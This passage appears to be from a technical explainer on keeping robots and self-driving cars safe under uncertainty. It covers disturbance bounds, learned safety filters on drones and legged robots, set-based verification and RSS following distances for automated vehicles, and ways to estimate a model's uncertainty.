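When a disturbance acts through the same input as the controls, the game has a simple solution. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) subtracts the largest disturbance from the largest control and treats the difference as the robot's maximum control. If the braking robot can brake at 5 m/s² and something may push it towards the wall at up to 2 m/s², it can only be sure of slowing at 3 m/s².

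| Largest push towards the wall | Braking that remains | Distance needed at 10 m/s | Highest safe speed 12 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 m/s² | 10 m | 11.0 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 16.7 m | 8.5 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 50 m | 4.9 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | none | cannot stop | 0 m/s |

With a bound of 5 m/s², the robot is safe only while it stands still. With any larger bound, the safe set is empty, because the push could drive the robot into the wall from any distance.

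Robust predictive control also allows for disturbances within a bound. A predictive controller plans a path a few seconds ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. One robust version plans as if there were no disturbances and uses a second controller to pull the robot back whenever it drifts off the path. Engineers calculate how far the robot can drift under the worst disturbance in the bound. The region within that distance of the path is the tracking tube, and the planner must find a path whose whole tube is clear of obstacles.

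Suppose wind can shift a drone by up to 0.1 metres per step and the second controller removes half of the existing error in each step. The error can then grow to 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2 metres. Without wind, the centre of a drone half a metre wide could be anywhere in a strip 1.5 metres wide in a 2-metre corridor. The tube takes 0.2 metres from each side of this strip and leaves 1.1 metres. If wind can shift the drone by 0.3 metres per step, the tube takes 0.6 metres from each side and leaves 0.3 metres. At 0.4 metres per step, the planner finds no permitted path and the drone can't enter the corridor.

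A tube usually takes less computation than the full game because the second controller is fixed in advance. It can also require a larger safety margin, since another controller might have kept the drone closer to its path.

### A quadrotor that learns its disturbance in flight

A wide bound leaves the robot little room to work, but the safety guarantee fails if the real disturbance exceeds the bound. Fisac and colleagues have the robot measure the disturbance, which they treat as an unknown function d(x) of the robot's state. As the robot moves, it records the difference between its measured acceleration and the model's prediction. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a range of plausible values, then uses these records to estimate the disturbance at states the robot hasn't visited. The 95% range at each state becomes the new bound, and a solver recomputes the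 safety value with it.

This recomputation takes seconds or minutes, so between updates the robot also checks whether the current bound still holds. It uses its latest measurements to calculate the probability that the disturbance at its present state is within the bound. If this probability falls below a chosen threshold, the robot switches to the safest policy, even when the safety value is positive.

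Retreating early helps because the bound does not have to be correct everywhere, as Fisac and colleagues prove. Suppose it is correct at every state where V equals 0.5 and wrong at every state where V is lower. A robot that starts above 0.5 can still stay safe, because the safest policy can stop V from falling below 0.5, but a robot that is already below 0.5 has lost this protection.

They tested the framework on two quadrotors, the Pelican and the lighter Hummingbird, in a room with a motion-capture system that measured their position. An onboard controller handled sideways motion, so the safety calculation needed only height and vertical speed. The failure set consisted of the floor and the ceiling, 2.8 metres above it. During the tests, a reinforcement-learning program was learning to make the drone follow a given height.

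In the first flight, the bound stayed fixed at ±1.5 m/s². The learning program started with all its parameters at zero, so it first let the Pelican fall. As the drone neared the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust, and the drone came to a hover just above the floor. The drone never crashed during the flight, but for a while the filter intervened so often that it slowed the learning, because the program could not observe the results of its own commands. After about 40 seconds the program got the drone to climb, and after 60 seconds the drone was roughly following the target, which alternated between 1.5 metres and 0.1 metres above the floor.

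The second flight began with the same bound, but this time the Pelican could revise it. After collecting 10 seconds of data, the drone took about 2 seconds to compute a new bound, and the resulting safe set was too large. It soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound and retreated upwards several times instead of following its target near the floor. With 20 seconds of data, it computed a third safe set, larger than the first but smaller than the second. It then followed the target again, with no further interventions caused by low confidence in the bound.

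For the third flight, Fisac and colleagues gave the Hummingbird a bound of ±2 m/s², which amply covered its normal model error. After about 45 seconds they switched on a fan on the floor, aimed at the drone's side and tilted slightly upwards, so that the air pushed harder the lower the drone flew. The drone used part of its thrust to stay level, which changed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include. Without the check on the bound, the drone hit the floor repeatedly. With the check, it detected the discrepancy near the floor, retreated and avoided the disturbed region for the rest of the flight. The safe set was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the check.

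The fan test suited this method well. The fan's effect grew gradually as the drone descended, so the drone had time to detect it, and there was calm air above to retreat to. If a gust filled the whole room, the drone would have nowhere to retreat. The theory also assumes that d depends only on the robot's state, but switching on a fan changes d even when the state stays the same. For slowly changing conditions, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that recent measurements count for more.

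The 95% also applies to each state separately. If the errors at 20 states were independent, the probability that the bound held at all of them would be only 36%. Errors at neighbouring states are related, so the real figure is higher, but calculating it takes a lot of computation. Fisac and colleagues describe a global check of this kind and note that numerical methods can handle only about 25 points at a time. The drones instead used a check on the present state, which takes less computation but does not by itself guarantee long-term safety.

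### Errors that grow with the action

The framework assumes that the model's error doesn't depend on what the robot does, but it often does. If a drone's propellers may deliver 10% more or less thrust than commanded, the error can reach 2 newtons at a command of 20 newtons, but only 0.2 newtons at a command of 2. A bound that ignores the command must allow for an error of 2 newtons even when the command is 2.

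*Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Wang, Borquez and Bansal, 2024) splits the error into two parts, d₁(x) + d₂(x)u. Because the second part grows with the action u, the safest policy applies full control in a direction only if this would raise the safety value even under the worst error. If no direction meets this test, the safest action is zero.

The method learns the dynamics with five neural networks and sets the bounds at three standard deviations of the networks' disagreement. In a simulation with 300 training samples, a pendulum had to stay within 108 degrees of upright for 0.7 seconds. The method's safe set lay entirely inside the true one. When only the networks' average prediction was used, with no bound, the safe set included unsafe states. A bound that varied with the state but not with the action gave a smaller safe set than the method did. A single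 bound for all states, taken from the model's past errors, gave an empty safe set because the worst errors determined the bound everywhere.

Wang and colleagues also tried the method on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, which carried a load at constant speed and had to stay inside a rectangle. They trained the networks on 120 drives of about five seconds each. Under the safest policy for the average prediction, the robot left the rectangle from both starting states tested. It stayed inside from two nearby states when the policy used the bound. These are only a handful of runs. Disagreement between networks also may not reflect the actual error, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because all five networks could be wrong in the same way.

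Both methods compute V on a grid, which limits them to a few dimensions. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (Shih, Meier and Rai) avoids the grid by training a safety policy in advance for many possible values of physical properties such as mass and inertia. While the robot runs, it estimates these properties and simulates the policy from its current state under several plausible values. If the simulated trajectories stay far enough from danger, the robot continues its task. The safe set starts small and changes as the estimate improves. Shih and colleagues tested this in simulation on an eight-dimensional quadrotor and a three-link arm.

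### Training against an adversary

In higher dimensions, the opponent can be a neural network too. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) trains two policies together in simulation, one that controls the robot and one that chooses the disturbance. A third network, the critic, estimates the safety value. The controller learns to raise the critic's estimate, and the disturbance policy learns to lower it.

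Training can go wrong if the controller adapts to one particular opponent. If the disturbance always pushes a drone to the left, the controller can learn to lean right and then crash when a push comes from the other side. According to *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), ISAACS counters this by updating the disturbance and the critic more often than the controller and by keeping a leaderboard of past opponents. *MAGICS* (2024) changes the training objectives to account for how the networks affect one another, and proves that training converges if it starts close enough to a solution.

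A learned opponent may still miss the most harmful disturbance, and the critic's safety values are then too high. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the learned controller as untrusted and check it while the robot is running. Before taking a task action, the robot simulates that action followed by the learned safety policy. It then surrounds the simulated path with a tube that contains every position it could reach under the bounded disturbance, with an allowance for the size of its body. If the tube is clear of obstacles, the action is safe as long as the model is accurate and the disturbance stays within the bound, however badly the networks were trained.

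ISAACS makes the game feasible for more complicated robots, but the designer still chooses the bound. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* points this out and proposes calibrating the bound from data instead.

### A bound estimated from the last few seconds

In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) let a four-legged robot estimate its own disturbance bound as it walks. Their model includes only position and heading, because the full dynamics of the legs have too many dimensions for a grid. In this model the robot goes exactly where its controller tells it to, so slipping, stumbling and the legs' tracking errors all count as disturbance.

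Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 scenes with random obstacles and random disturbance bounds and solved the game for each on a grid. They then trained a network to predict the safety value from the robot's state, the bound and a scan from a LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances. The robot can therefore obtain a safety value in new surroundings without solving the game again. They raised the filter's threshold to 0.49 metres because the network overestimated the value by more than that in at most 1% of validation cases.

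To estimate the bound, the robot compares its actual position with the one the simple model predicts from the last two seconds of commands. If the two differ by half a metre, the average disturbance was 0.25 m/s. The robot collects such estimates over a further two-second window, discards the most extreme fifth, and sets the bound to the mean of the rest plus two standard deviations. On a slippery floor the bound grows, so the filter intervenes earlier.

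Lin and colleagues tested the filter on a Unitree Go1 in an obstacle course, first on the normal floor and then with an oil-soaked tarpaulin in front of the first obstacle. They used five combinations of planner and walking controller, with ten trials of each. The totals are:

| Floor | Filter | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | none | 19 of 50 | 31 | 0 |
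| Normal | with estimated bound | 47 of 50 | 1 | 2 |
| Slippery | none | 2 of 50 | 48 | 0 |
| Slippery | with estimated bound | 40 of 50 | 9 | 1 |

Two of the five combinations used a planner with no obstacle avoidance, which partly explains the poor results without a filter. A more demanding comparison is with Agile But Safe, an earlier safety system that was built around one walking controller and does not estimate the disturbance. With that controller on the normal floor, Agile But Safe succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the new filter in all 10. On the oil, Agile But Safe succeeded twice and the new filter eight times.

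A filter with a poor bound can be worse than no filter. In simulations by Lin and colleagues, a robot using the same controller throughout reached its goal in 75% of trials without a filter and in 91% with the full filter. When they removed only the disturbance estimate from the filter, success fell to 40%. The robot collided more often than it did without a filter, and it ran out of time in a quarter of the trials.

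Lin and colleagues trace the remaining collisions partly to disturbances larger than the estimated bound and to the delay before the estimate responds. Each comparison covers two seconds, during which the robot walks 4 metres at 2 m/s, so it may reach an obstacle before the bound accounts for the oil. The robot also stalled in tight spaces when the estimate was large. To get it through narrow corridors, they ignored LiDAR readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot and dropped the 0.49-metre margin.

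### Recent flights with wind and payloads

Several groups have since flown small drones with filters that adapt even faster. In *LBA-CBF* (2026), the filter searches 250,000 combinations of sideways forces for those that best match the drone's last few movements. It then corrects the commanded acceleration so that the drone avoids a round obstacle. The experiments included hovering in wind, flying to a goal in wind and carrying a swinging payload, whose pull keeps changing. The filter kept the drone safe with the payload. It searches only forces of up to 0.2 newtons along each axis in wind and 0.1 newtons with the payload, so a designer still sets the outer limit.

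The filter in *Neural Barriers* (2026) recalibrates its error bound ten times a second, using data from only about the last second of flight. The test vehicle was a 38-gram Crazyflie drone, which flew among obstacles while fans blew air at 7.62 m/s. The short window lets the filter respond quickly to new wind, but if strong gusts come ten seconds apart, the filter will have discarded the data from one before the next arrives.

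*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes another Crazyflie that avoided obstacles with only four laser range sensors, spinning as it flew to build up a map. Tests of the same approach on a ground robot show why engineers also keep a physical margin. The safety value sometimes dropped slightly below zero, perhaps because of model error or sensor noise, but the robot did not collide because the filter treated every obstacle as larger than it was.

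### One step outside the bound

A robust guarantee has the form "if the disturbance stays within the bound, the robot stays safe", so it does not cover larger disturbances. Some of these are harmless. For example, a wind that pushes the braking robot away from the wall helps it stop. For the rest, the outcome depends on how far they exceed the bound and how much margin remains. The filter designed for 3 m/s² starts braking 17.7 metres from the wall. If the floor allows 2.9 m/s², the robot stops with about 40 centimetres to spare. At 2.5 m/s², it hits the wall at 3.4 m/s.

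A learned safety value is also limited by the range of its training data. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) tests this with a simulated ten-dimensional quadrotor in rooms of the training size and in one with nine times the floor area. When a scene went beyond the training range, two existing methods labelled nearly as many states safe as they had within it, and the drone collided from some of those states. The proposed method had the fewest collisions in every setting because it labelled fewer states safe in unfamiliar surroundings. As a result, it also rejected some states from which the drone could have avoided a collision.

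A bound can also fail because it covers the wrong kind of change. In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a four-legged robot walked through four waypoints while a Crazyflie drone flew nearby. The model used in training assumed that the drone kept a constant heading and speed, but in the test it turned towards the robot at random moments. When the drone turned into the robot's path, a filter based on ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi reachability let the robot collide with it. The paper's method, which trains against adversarial disturbances, avoided the collision and performed best overall, followed by a filter based on the Isaacs game. A bound that allowed every turn the drone can physically make would cover this case, but would also keep the robot further from the drone when the drone is only flying past.

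## What other road users might do

Other road users react to what the robot does, unlike a gust of wind. A driver in the next lane may brake to let a robot car in or speed up to keep it out, and the choice can depend on how the robot car moves over.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives an example of how a simulator can mislead a safety test. The simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving policy almost perfectly. Engineers then replace the policy, and on rare occasions the new one makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may well miss these crashes, because the old policy never made that manoeuvre and nobody checked how the simulated drivers respond to it.

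Tyres limit how hard a car can turn or brake, but no law of physics stops a driver from steering into oncoming traffic. The designer of a robot car therefore has to decide which manoeuvres by other road users the car must be able to handle safely: all that are physically possible, all that the traffic rules allow, or all that are likely according to a learned predictor.

### Everything physically possible

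In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff assume that other cars can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s². If a car could do this in any direction, then after t seconds it could be anywhere within ½ × 8 × t² metres of the point it would reach at constant velocity. This distance is 4 metres after one second, 16 metres after two and 100 metres after five. A lane is about 3.5 metres wide, so an oncoming car could be in the robot's lane in less than a second.

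A robot that had to rule out every collision another driver could cause could not use a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. Stopping would not help, because an oncoming car could still hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it. They show that a car in the middle of dense traffic has no absolutely safe action, because it cannot stop the cars around it from hitting it.

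When a safety layer falls back on physical limits alone to predict another car's motion, it can slow a vehicle for a car that is moving out of its way. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) describes a recording from Munich in which a car left the road to enter a parking area missing from the digital map. Without lanes to confine it, the region the car might occupy grew until it covered the test vehicle's own position, and the software could not approve a new plan. The test vehicle would have slowed from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s within 1.75 seconds.

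### Everything the traffic rules allow

The law requires drivers to stay on their own side of the road, and most do. Set-based prediction uses such rules to shrink the region that each road user might occupy. In tests at Carnegie Mellon University, Althoff and Dolan checked a car's plans against such regions while it drove (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014).

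In the framework by Pek and colleagues, the software starts from all the positions and speeds that a road user might have, given the measurement error. It looks up a motion model for that class of road user, such as a car, cyclist or pedestrian, and calculates everywhere the road user could get to in each interval of the next few seconds. For vehicles, it assumes that

- acceleration stays below a fixed limit,
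- nobody reverses in a lane,
- nobody accelerates beyond a set speed, and
- nobody changes into a lane with the opposite driving direction.

If a driver breaks one of these rules, the software drops that rule for that driver and keeps it for everyone else. For example, the software assumes that an oncoming car will stay in its lane until the car crosses the centre line, after which it must allow for the car on both sides of the road.

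These regions still grow with time, so a plan for the next ten seconds would rarely pass the check. The safety layer gets around this by checking only the first part of the plan, followed by an emergency manoeuvre. It repeats the following steps in every planning cycle:

1. The ordinary planner proposes a path, usually based on what others will most likely do.
2. The safety layer predicts the regions that others might occupy.
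3. It computes a fail-safe trajectory, which branches off the proposed path and brakes or swerves to a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill outside an intersection.
4. It checks that the car, with an allowance for steering and braking errors, cannot overlap any of the predicted regions on the first part of the path or on the fail-safe trajectory.

If the check succeeds, the car drives the first part of the path and the cycle repeats. If it fails, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle, which has already passed the check. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes this as a proof by induction: the car starts with a verified fail-safe trajectory and takes a new step only if it will still have one afterwards.

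A gentle fail-safe trajectory makes the car more cautious, because it takes longer to complete. From 15 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 1.9 seconds, during which another car could depart from its expected position by 14 metres under the physical limit above. At 4 m/s², stopping takes twice as long (3.75 seconds) and the departure could be four times as large (56 metres). *Tackling Occlusions* uses 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and caution.

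### The 2020 study

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, define legal safety as never causing an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. They applied their safety layer to critical scenes recorded in real urban traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner did not account for other road users.

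Pek's thesis describes three such scenes, recorded by a BMW test vehicle in and around Munich: a left turn across oncoming traffic, a lane change in dense traffic, and a pedestrian who steps into the road while looking at his phone. In the left turn, the layer rejected the planned path from 2.4 to 5.4 seconds into the scene, because the car might have had to wait for a cyclist while an oncoming vehicle reached the intersection. It approved the turn as soon as the cyclist had passed. In the lane change, the car always had a fail-safe trajectory but never needed one.

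Pek repeated the left turn and the pedestrian scene with three planners, one of which ignored all other road users. The layer intervened more often with that planner, and the car braked at up to 6 m/s² in the left turn. The car still avoided the pedestrian, and its average speed in that scene was slightly higher (6.36 m/s) than with the planner that predicted other people's most likely motion (6.09 m/s). The layer therefore does not depend on a sensible planner, which makes it attractive for learned controllers.

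The pedestrian scene is weaker evidence than it seems. The specification forbids crossing in front of traffic, so the standard prediction would have kept the man on the pavement. Pek removed that rule for this pedestrian in advance and suggests that a separate predictive module could make this decision. The test shows that the car avoids a jaywalker when its prediction already allows for one, but not whether such a module would detect him in time.

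All three scenes also used recordings, so the other road users could not respond to the car. The tests therefore cannot show whether a cautious stop would have confused the driver behind. A further 127 experiments used the real vehicle on a closed track, with foam dummies as stationary obstacles and simulated moving obstacles. In some runs, a planner was set to produce random paths towards a dummy car, and the layer braked or swerved in time. These runs show that the vehicle can physically follow its fail-safe trajectories, including swerves with a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s².

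Pek had a person drive a 17-kilometre route between Munich and Unterschleißheim, then checked the recordings to find out how often the layer would intervene in ordinary traffic. The layer assessed the driver's current control input, assumed constant for six seconds, instead of a planner's path. On the drive with the most interventions, it rejected the input in 101 of 6,157 checks.

| Reason for rejection | Number | Pek's judgement |
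|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car in front | 26 | justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the road | 3 | justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | unnecessary |
| Solver failed to find a trajectory | 14 | unnecessary |
| Vehicle left the mapped road | 7 | unnecessary |

Pek concludes that the layer rarely intervenes, since it rejected less than 2% of checks. But it makes almost five checks a second, so even this small share included 54 unnecessary rejections in 21 minutes, or more than two a minute. Some of these came in clusters, and more complete traffic rules would prevent many of them. Pek also reports that the layer approved no unsafe situation, which follows from defining a situation as safe if it is safe under the specified rules.

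Computation time is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Pek notes that earlier methods were too slow for planners that update their path 20 or more times a second. On the recorded drives, prediction and fail-safe planning together took about 36 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for 20 updates a second.

### How much distance is enough

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, also requires only that a robot car never cause an accident. It turns the legal duty of care into formulas, including the duty to allow for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. If every car followed RSS, there would be no accidents in the model.

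Its best-known formula gives the distance that a car must keep from the one in front. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes only moderately:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the rear car's speed, ρ its reaction time, a its greatest acceleration during that time, and b its deceleration when it then brakes. The front car has speed w and brakes with deceleration B. If the formula gives a negative result, the required distance is zero.

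Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, and then brakes at 4 m/s². During the reaction time, it travels up to 10.25 metres and reaches up to 21 m/s. It then needs up to 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops after 20²/16 = 25 metres. The rear car must therefore keep a distance of 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. This gap of about two seconds is close to the legal minimum Pek gives for Germany.

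Most of the result depends on what the designer assumes about the front car:

| The front car | Its stopping distance | Gap required |
|---|---|---|
| brakes at 4 m/s² | 50 m | 15.4 m |
| brakes at 8 m/s² | 25 m | 40.4 m |
| brakes at 10 m/s² | 20 m | 45.4 m |
| stops dead against an obstacle | 0 m | 65.4 m |

The last row covers a physically possible event, but other cars would constantly cut in front of a robot that left 65 metres in city traffic. RSS leaves the choice of values to discussion with regulators. This makes the assumption explicit, but a regulator who chooses 8 m/s² accepts that the robot may hit a car that stops faster.

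*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about moving systems, to prove that cars that follow RSS do not collide along the direction of travel. The proof is about a model of the cars, so it does not establish how hard a real car in front will brake.

### What a learned predictor considers likely

Traffic rules allow many actions that road users rarely take. For example, a pedestrian on the pavement may legally turn round and run, and a driver with the right of way may still yield. A predictor trained on recorded traffic can forecast a single path for each person, but the robot then needs an estimate of how far that forecast might be wrong.

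Conformal prediction provides such a margin by comparing earlier forecasts with what people then did. For each future time step it gives a radius around the forecast position, and the planner keeps the car outside these circles. Suppose the radius is 0.3 metres one second ahead and 1 metre three seconds ahead. A car could then pass a pedestrian walking along the pavement without slowing down, even though the pedestrian could physically step into the road.

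The chosen probability has to apply to the whole path. Suppose a forecast has 20 steps and the person should stay inside all 20 circles with 95% probability. A simple method is to require 99.75% at each step, because the chance of leaving at least one circle is then at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%. This makes each circle larger than a 95% circle.

Lindemann and Deshmukh's tutorial *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* explains that the guarantee holds for any predictor, however it works. But the guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and it holds only on average across cases. If children make up 5% of pedestrians, a 95% region could miss the path of every child.

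The robot's own behavior can break the requirement. If engineers calibrate the circles with a car that stops for everyone, pedestrians will walk confidently in front of it. A more assertive car will make some of them hesitate or step back, and the errors recorded with the first car will no longer apply. One response is to make the forecast depend on the robot's plan. Slides from the Intent Robotics Lab describe a method by Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2025) that predicts how the person will react to each of the robot's candidate plans.

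Another response is to monitor whether the person still behaves as the model predicts. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues developed this idea in 2018 for a quadrotor flying near a walking person. The model assumes that people tend to choose actions that serve their goal, and gives each action u a probability proportional to

exp(β R(u))

where R(u) measures how well the action serves the goal. If β is large, the person almost always takes the best action. If β is zero, all actions are equally likely, so the model has nothing useful to say about this person. The robot doesn't know β, so it updates its belief about β after every movement it observes.

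For example, suppose a quadrotor uses a model that predicts a person will walk to a door. At each step, she can move in one of five directions. If the model fits her, she moves towards the door with 80% probability and in each other direction with 5%. If it doesn't fit, she moves in each direction with 20% probability. The quadrotor starts out 90% confident that the model fits and guards only against directions with a probability of at least 10%.

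| What the robot has seen | Confidence in the model | Probability of each direction away from the door |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 90% | 6.5% |
| one step sideways | 69% | 9.6% |
| two steps sideways | 36% | 14.6% |

After the person takes two steps sideways, the robot guards against all five directions and keeps further away. She might be avoiding a puddle that the robot cannot see, but the robot can become more careful without knowing about it. If she then steps towards the door, the robot's confidence rises back to 69% and it can fly closer.

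The lab's slides combine this with the worst-case game from the previous section, but allow the opponent only actions to which the model assigns a high enough probability. As confidence falls, the set of permitted actions expands towards the full set. When people behave as modelled, the robot can complete merges that it would have aborted under the full worst-case game.

### Learned drivers with a verified fallback

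Since the safety layer accepts paths from any planner, engineers can put a learned planner above it. *SanDRA* (2025) does this with a large language model that makes driving decisions, such as accelerating and following the car in front. The software first calculates all the states the car could reach while carrying out the decision. It then removes states that overlap the set-based prediction of other vehicles or break rules such as keeping a safe distance. The remaining states show how the car could still carry out the decision.

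*SanDRA* uses two predictions of how other vehicles will move. It uses their most likely paths to apply the traffic rules, which often depend on how vehicles interact, and a set-based prediction to determine which states are forbidden for safety. A wrong guess about the likely path could therefore lead to a rude or illegal manoeuvre, but should not cause a collision as long as the other vehicles stay within the predicted sets. In parallel, the software computes fail-safe trajectories that end in a permanently safe state.

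*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) instead builds the fallback into each of the car's driving behaviours. Each behaviour must supply a planned path and a fail-safe trajectory, and a verifier checks the fail-safe trajectory against the regions other road users could occupy in the worst case. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses reachability in the learning itself, but a learned safety value, unlike the fail-safe trajectory in *SanDRA*, does not come with a check for the current situation.

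### A thrown pedestrian and an unfamiliar vehicle

Suppose another car hits a pedestrian standing 3 metres from the robot's lane and throws her towards the lane at 8 m/s. She reaches it in just under 0.4 seconds. The robot is driving at 10 m/s, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs 9.25 metres to stop. If she lands 5 metres ahead of the robot, it will hit her.

A car that prepared for everything physically possible would have to pass every pedestrian slowly enough to stop in time. Its designer would also have to allow for a crash pushing a pedestrian. Pek and colleagues assume that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s², a limit meant for people moving on their own feet. Under this limit, a pedestrian starting from a standstill could move only 5 centimetres in 0.4 seconds.

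The traffic rules do not help here, because a pedestrian does not choose to be thrown into the lane. The safety layer can enlarge its prediction once it sees her there, but it verified the stored fail-safe trajectory against a region that did not include her. Braking will probably reduce the harm, although the proof no longer applies. In an interview for Wells's *A next-gen safety algorithm may be the future of self-driving cars*, Pek describes the car as "100 percent safe against legal safety". The Munich researchers told Tech Briefs that they can rule out self-inflicted accidents. Both claims could still be true if the robot hit and injured the pedestrian.

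A learned forecast would place her on the pavement, since the calibration data contain few people whom a car has just hit. A planner that monitors its own confidence would react only after observations that contradicted its prediction. If it needed two and observed her five times a second, it would widen its prediction after 0.4 seconds, by which time she would already be in the lane. Even then, it would widen the prediction only to the largest set of actions the designer allowed for a person, which may not include flying through the air at 8 m/s.

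An unfamiliar vehicle gives the robot more time. For example, a new electric vehicle might have a standing rider and be able to accelerate at 3 m/s². If the robot classifies it as a pedestrian, the set-based prediction allows for only 1.2 metres of movement from a standstill in two seconds, but the vehicle can move 6 metres. The limit of 8 m/s² for cars would allow for 16 metres, which is more than enough. A broad physical limit works well here because tyre grip limits how hard any vehicle that relies on tyres can accelerate.

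A new type of vehicle may brake harder than existing ones. If the vehicle in front brakes at 10 m/s² and the robot has left only the 40.4-metre gap calculated for braking at 8 m/s², the robot will hit it at 6.3 m/s. Legislators may not yet have decided whether the new vehicle belongs on the road, in the cycle lane or on the pavement. A learned predictor will forecast the vehicle's path from whatever the vehicle resembles, and the predictor's past errors on pedestrians and bicycles do not show how wrong that forecast is.

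The robot could use the broadest limits for anything it can't classify and narrower ones for familiar road users. It would then drive cautiously around the new vehicle and normally around everyone else. This only works if the classifier flags the vehicle as unknown instead of confidently labelling it a pedestrian.

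## Knowing what the model does not know

An ordinary neural network doesn't flag an unfamiliar vehicle as unknown, so engineers add an estimate of how reliable the network's output is.

### Noise and ignorance

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of water, and a model predicts how far the cup will tilt during each movement. Each time the arm repeats a movement, the tilt will differ a little because the water sloshes and the grip shifts. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains however much data engineers gather. If the arm has never held a jug, the prediction for a jug also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. A few trial lifts would reduce it.

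Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends only on the input, so the jug is out-of-distribution even if the model happens to predict its tilt exactly. Error is the difference between the prediction and what happens. A familiar cup may tilt unusually far by chance, so the prediction can be wrong even when the model had enough data. The robot can measure the error only afterwards, but it needs to know the uncertainty before it moves.

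A common way to estimate both kinds of uncertainty is to train several networks on the same data, each from a different random starting point. Each network m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². For M networks whose average prediction is μ̄, the total variance is

(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The average of the networks' own variances estimates the noise. The spread of their predictions, or ensemble disagreement, estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

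Suppose three networks all predict a tilt of 2 degrees with a standard deviation of 3. The total variance is 9, and all of it is noise. Now suppose they predict −5, 2 and 9 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average is still 2 degrees, but noise contributes only 0.25 to the variance and disagreement contributes (49 + 0 + 49)/3 = 32.7, for a total of about 32.9.

If the water spills at a tilt of more than 8 degrees, the risk in the noisy case is about 2% per movement, and more training data won't lower it. The robot should allow for the noise by moving more slowly or carrying less water. When the networks disagree, one predicts an almost certain spill and the other two predict none. Averaging their predictions gives a risk of about 33%, but this figure only reflects how many of the three networks predict a spill. The robot should find out which network is right, for example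 by lifting the cup a centimetre and measuring the tilt. If that test could do harm, it should leave the cup where it is or ask a person.

### Distance from the data

A Gaussian process, the statistical model that Fisac and colleagues used on their drones, has a formula for epistemic uncertainty. The designer first chooses a function k(x, x′) for how closely the values at two inputs are related. A common choice is

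k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²))

where s² is the variance before any measurement and ℓ is the distance over which values stay similar. After some measurements, the remaining variance at a new input x is

v(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

Here kₓ is the vector of covariances between x and the measured inputs, K is the matrix of covariances among the measured inputs, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that the measurements remove.

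Suppose a drone measures how hard the wind pushes it at one spot in a corridor, with s² = 1, ℓ = 1 metre and σ² = 0.25. The table gives v(x) at different distances from that spot.

| Distance from the spot | After 1 measurement | After 100 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.20 | 0.0025 |
| 1 m | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 3 m | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A hundred measurements of the wind at one spot almost eliminate the epistemic uncertainty there, although each new reading will still have a noise variance of 0.25. They provide almost no information about the wind 3 metres away.

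The formula uses the locations of the drone's measurements but not their values. If someone switches on a fan and the new readings contradict the old ones, v(x) will still shrink as long as k and σ² stay fixed. A drone therefore also needs a check that compares its latest measurements with the predictions, like the one that kept the Hummingbird off the floor.

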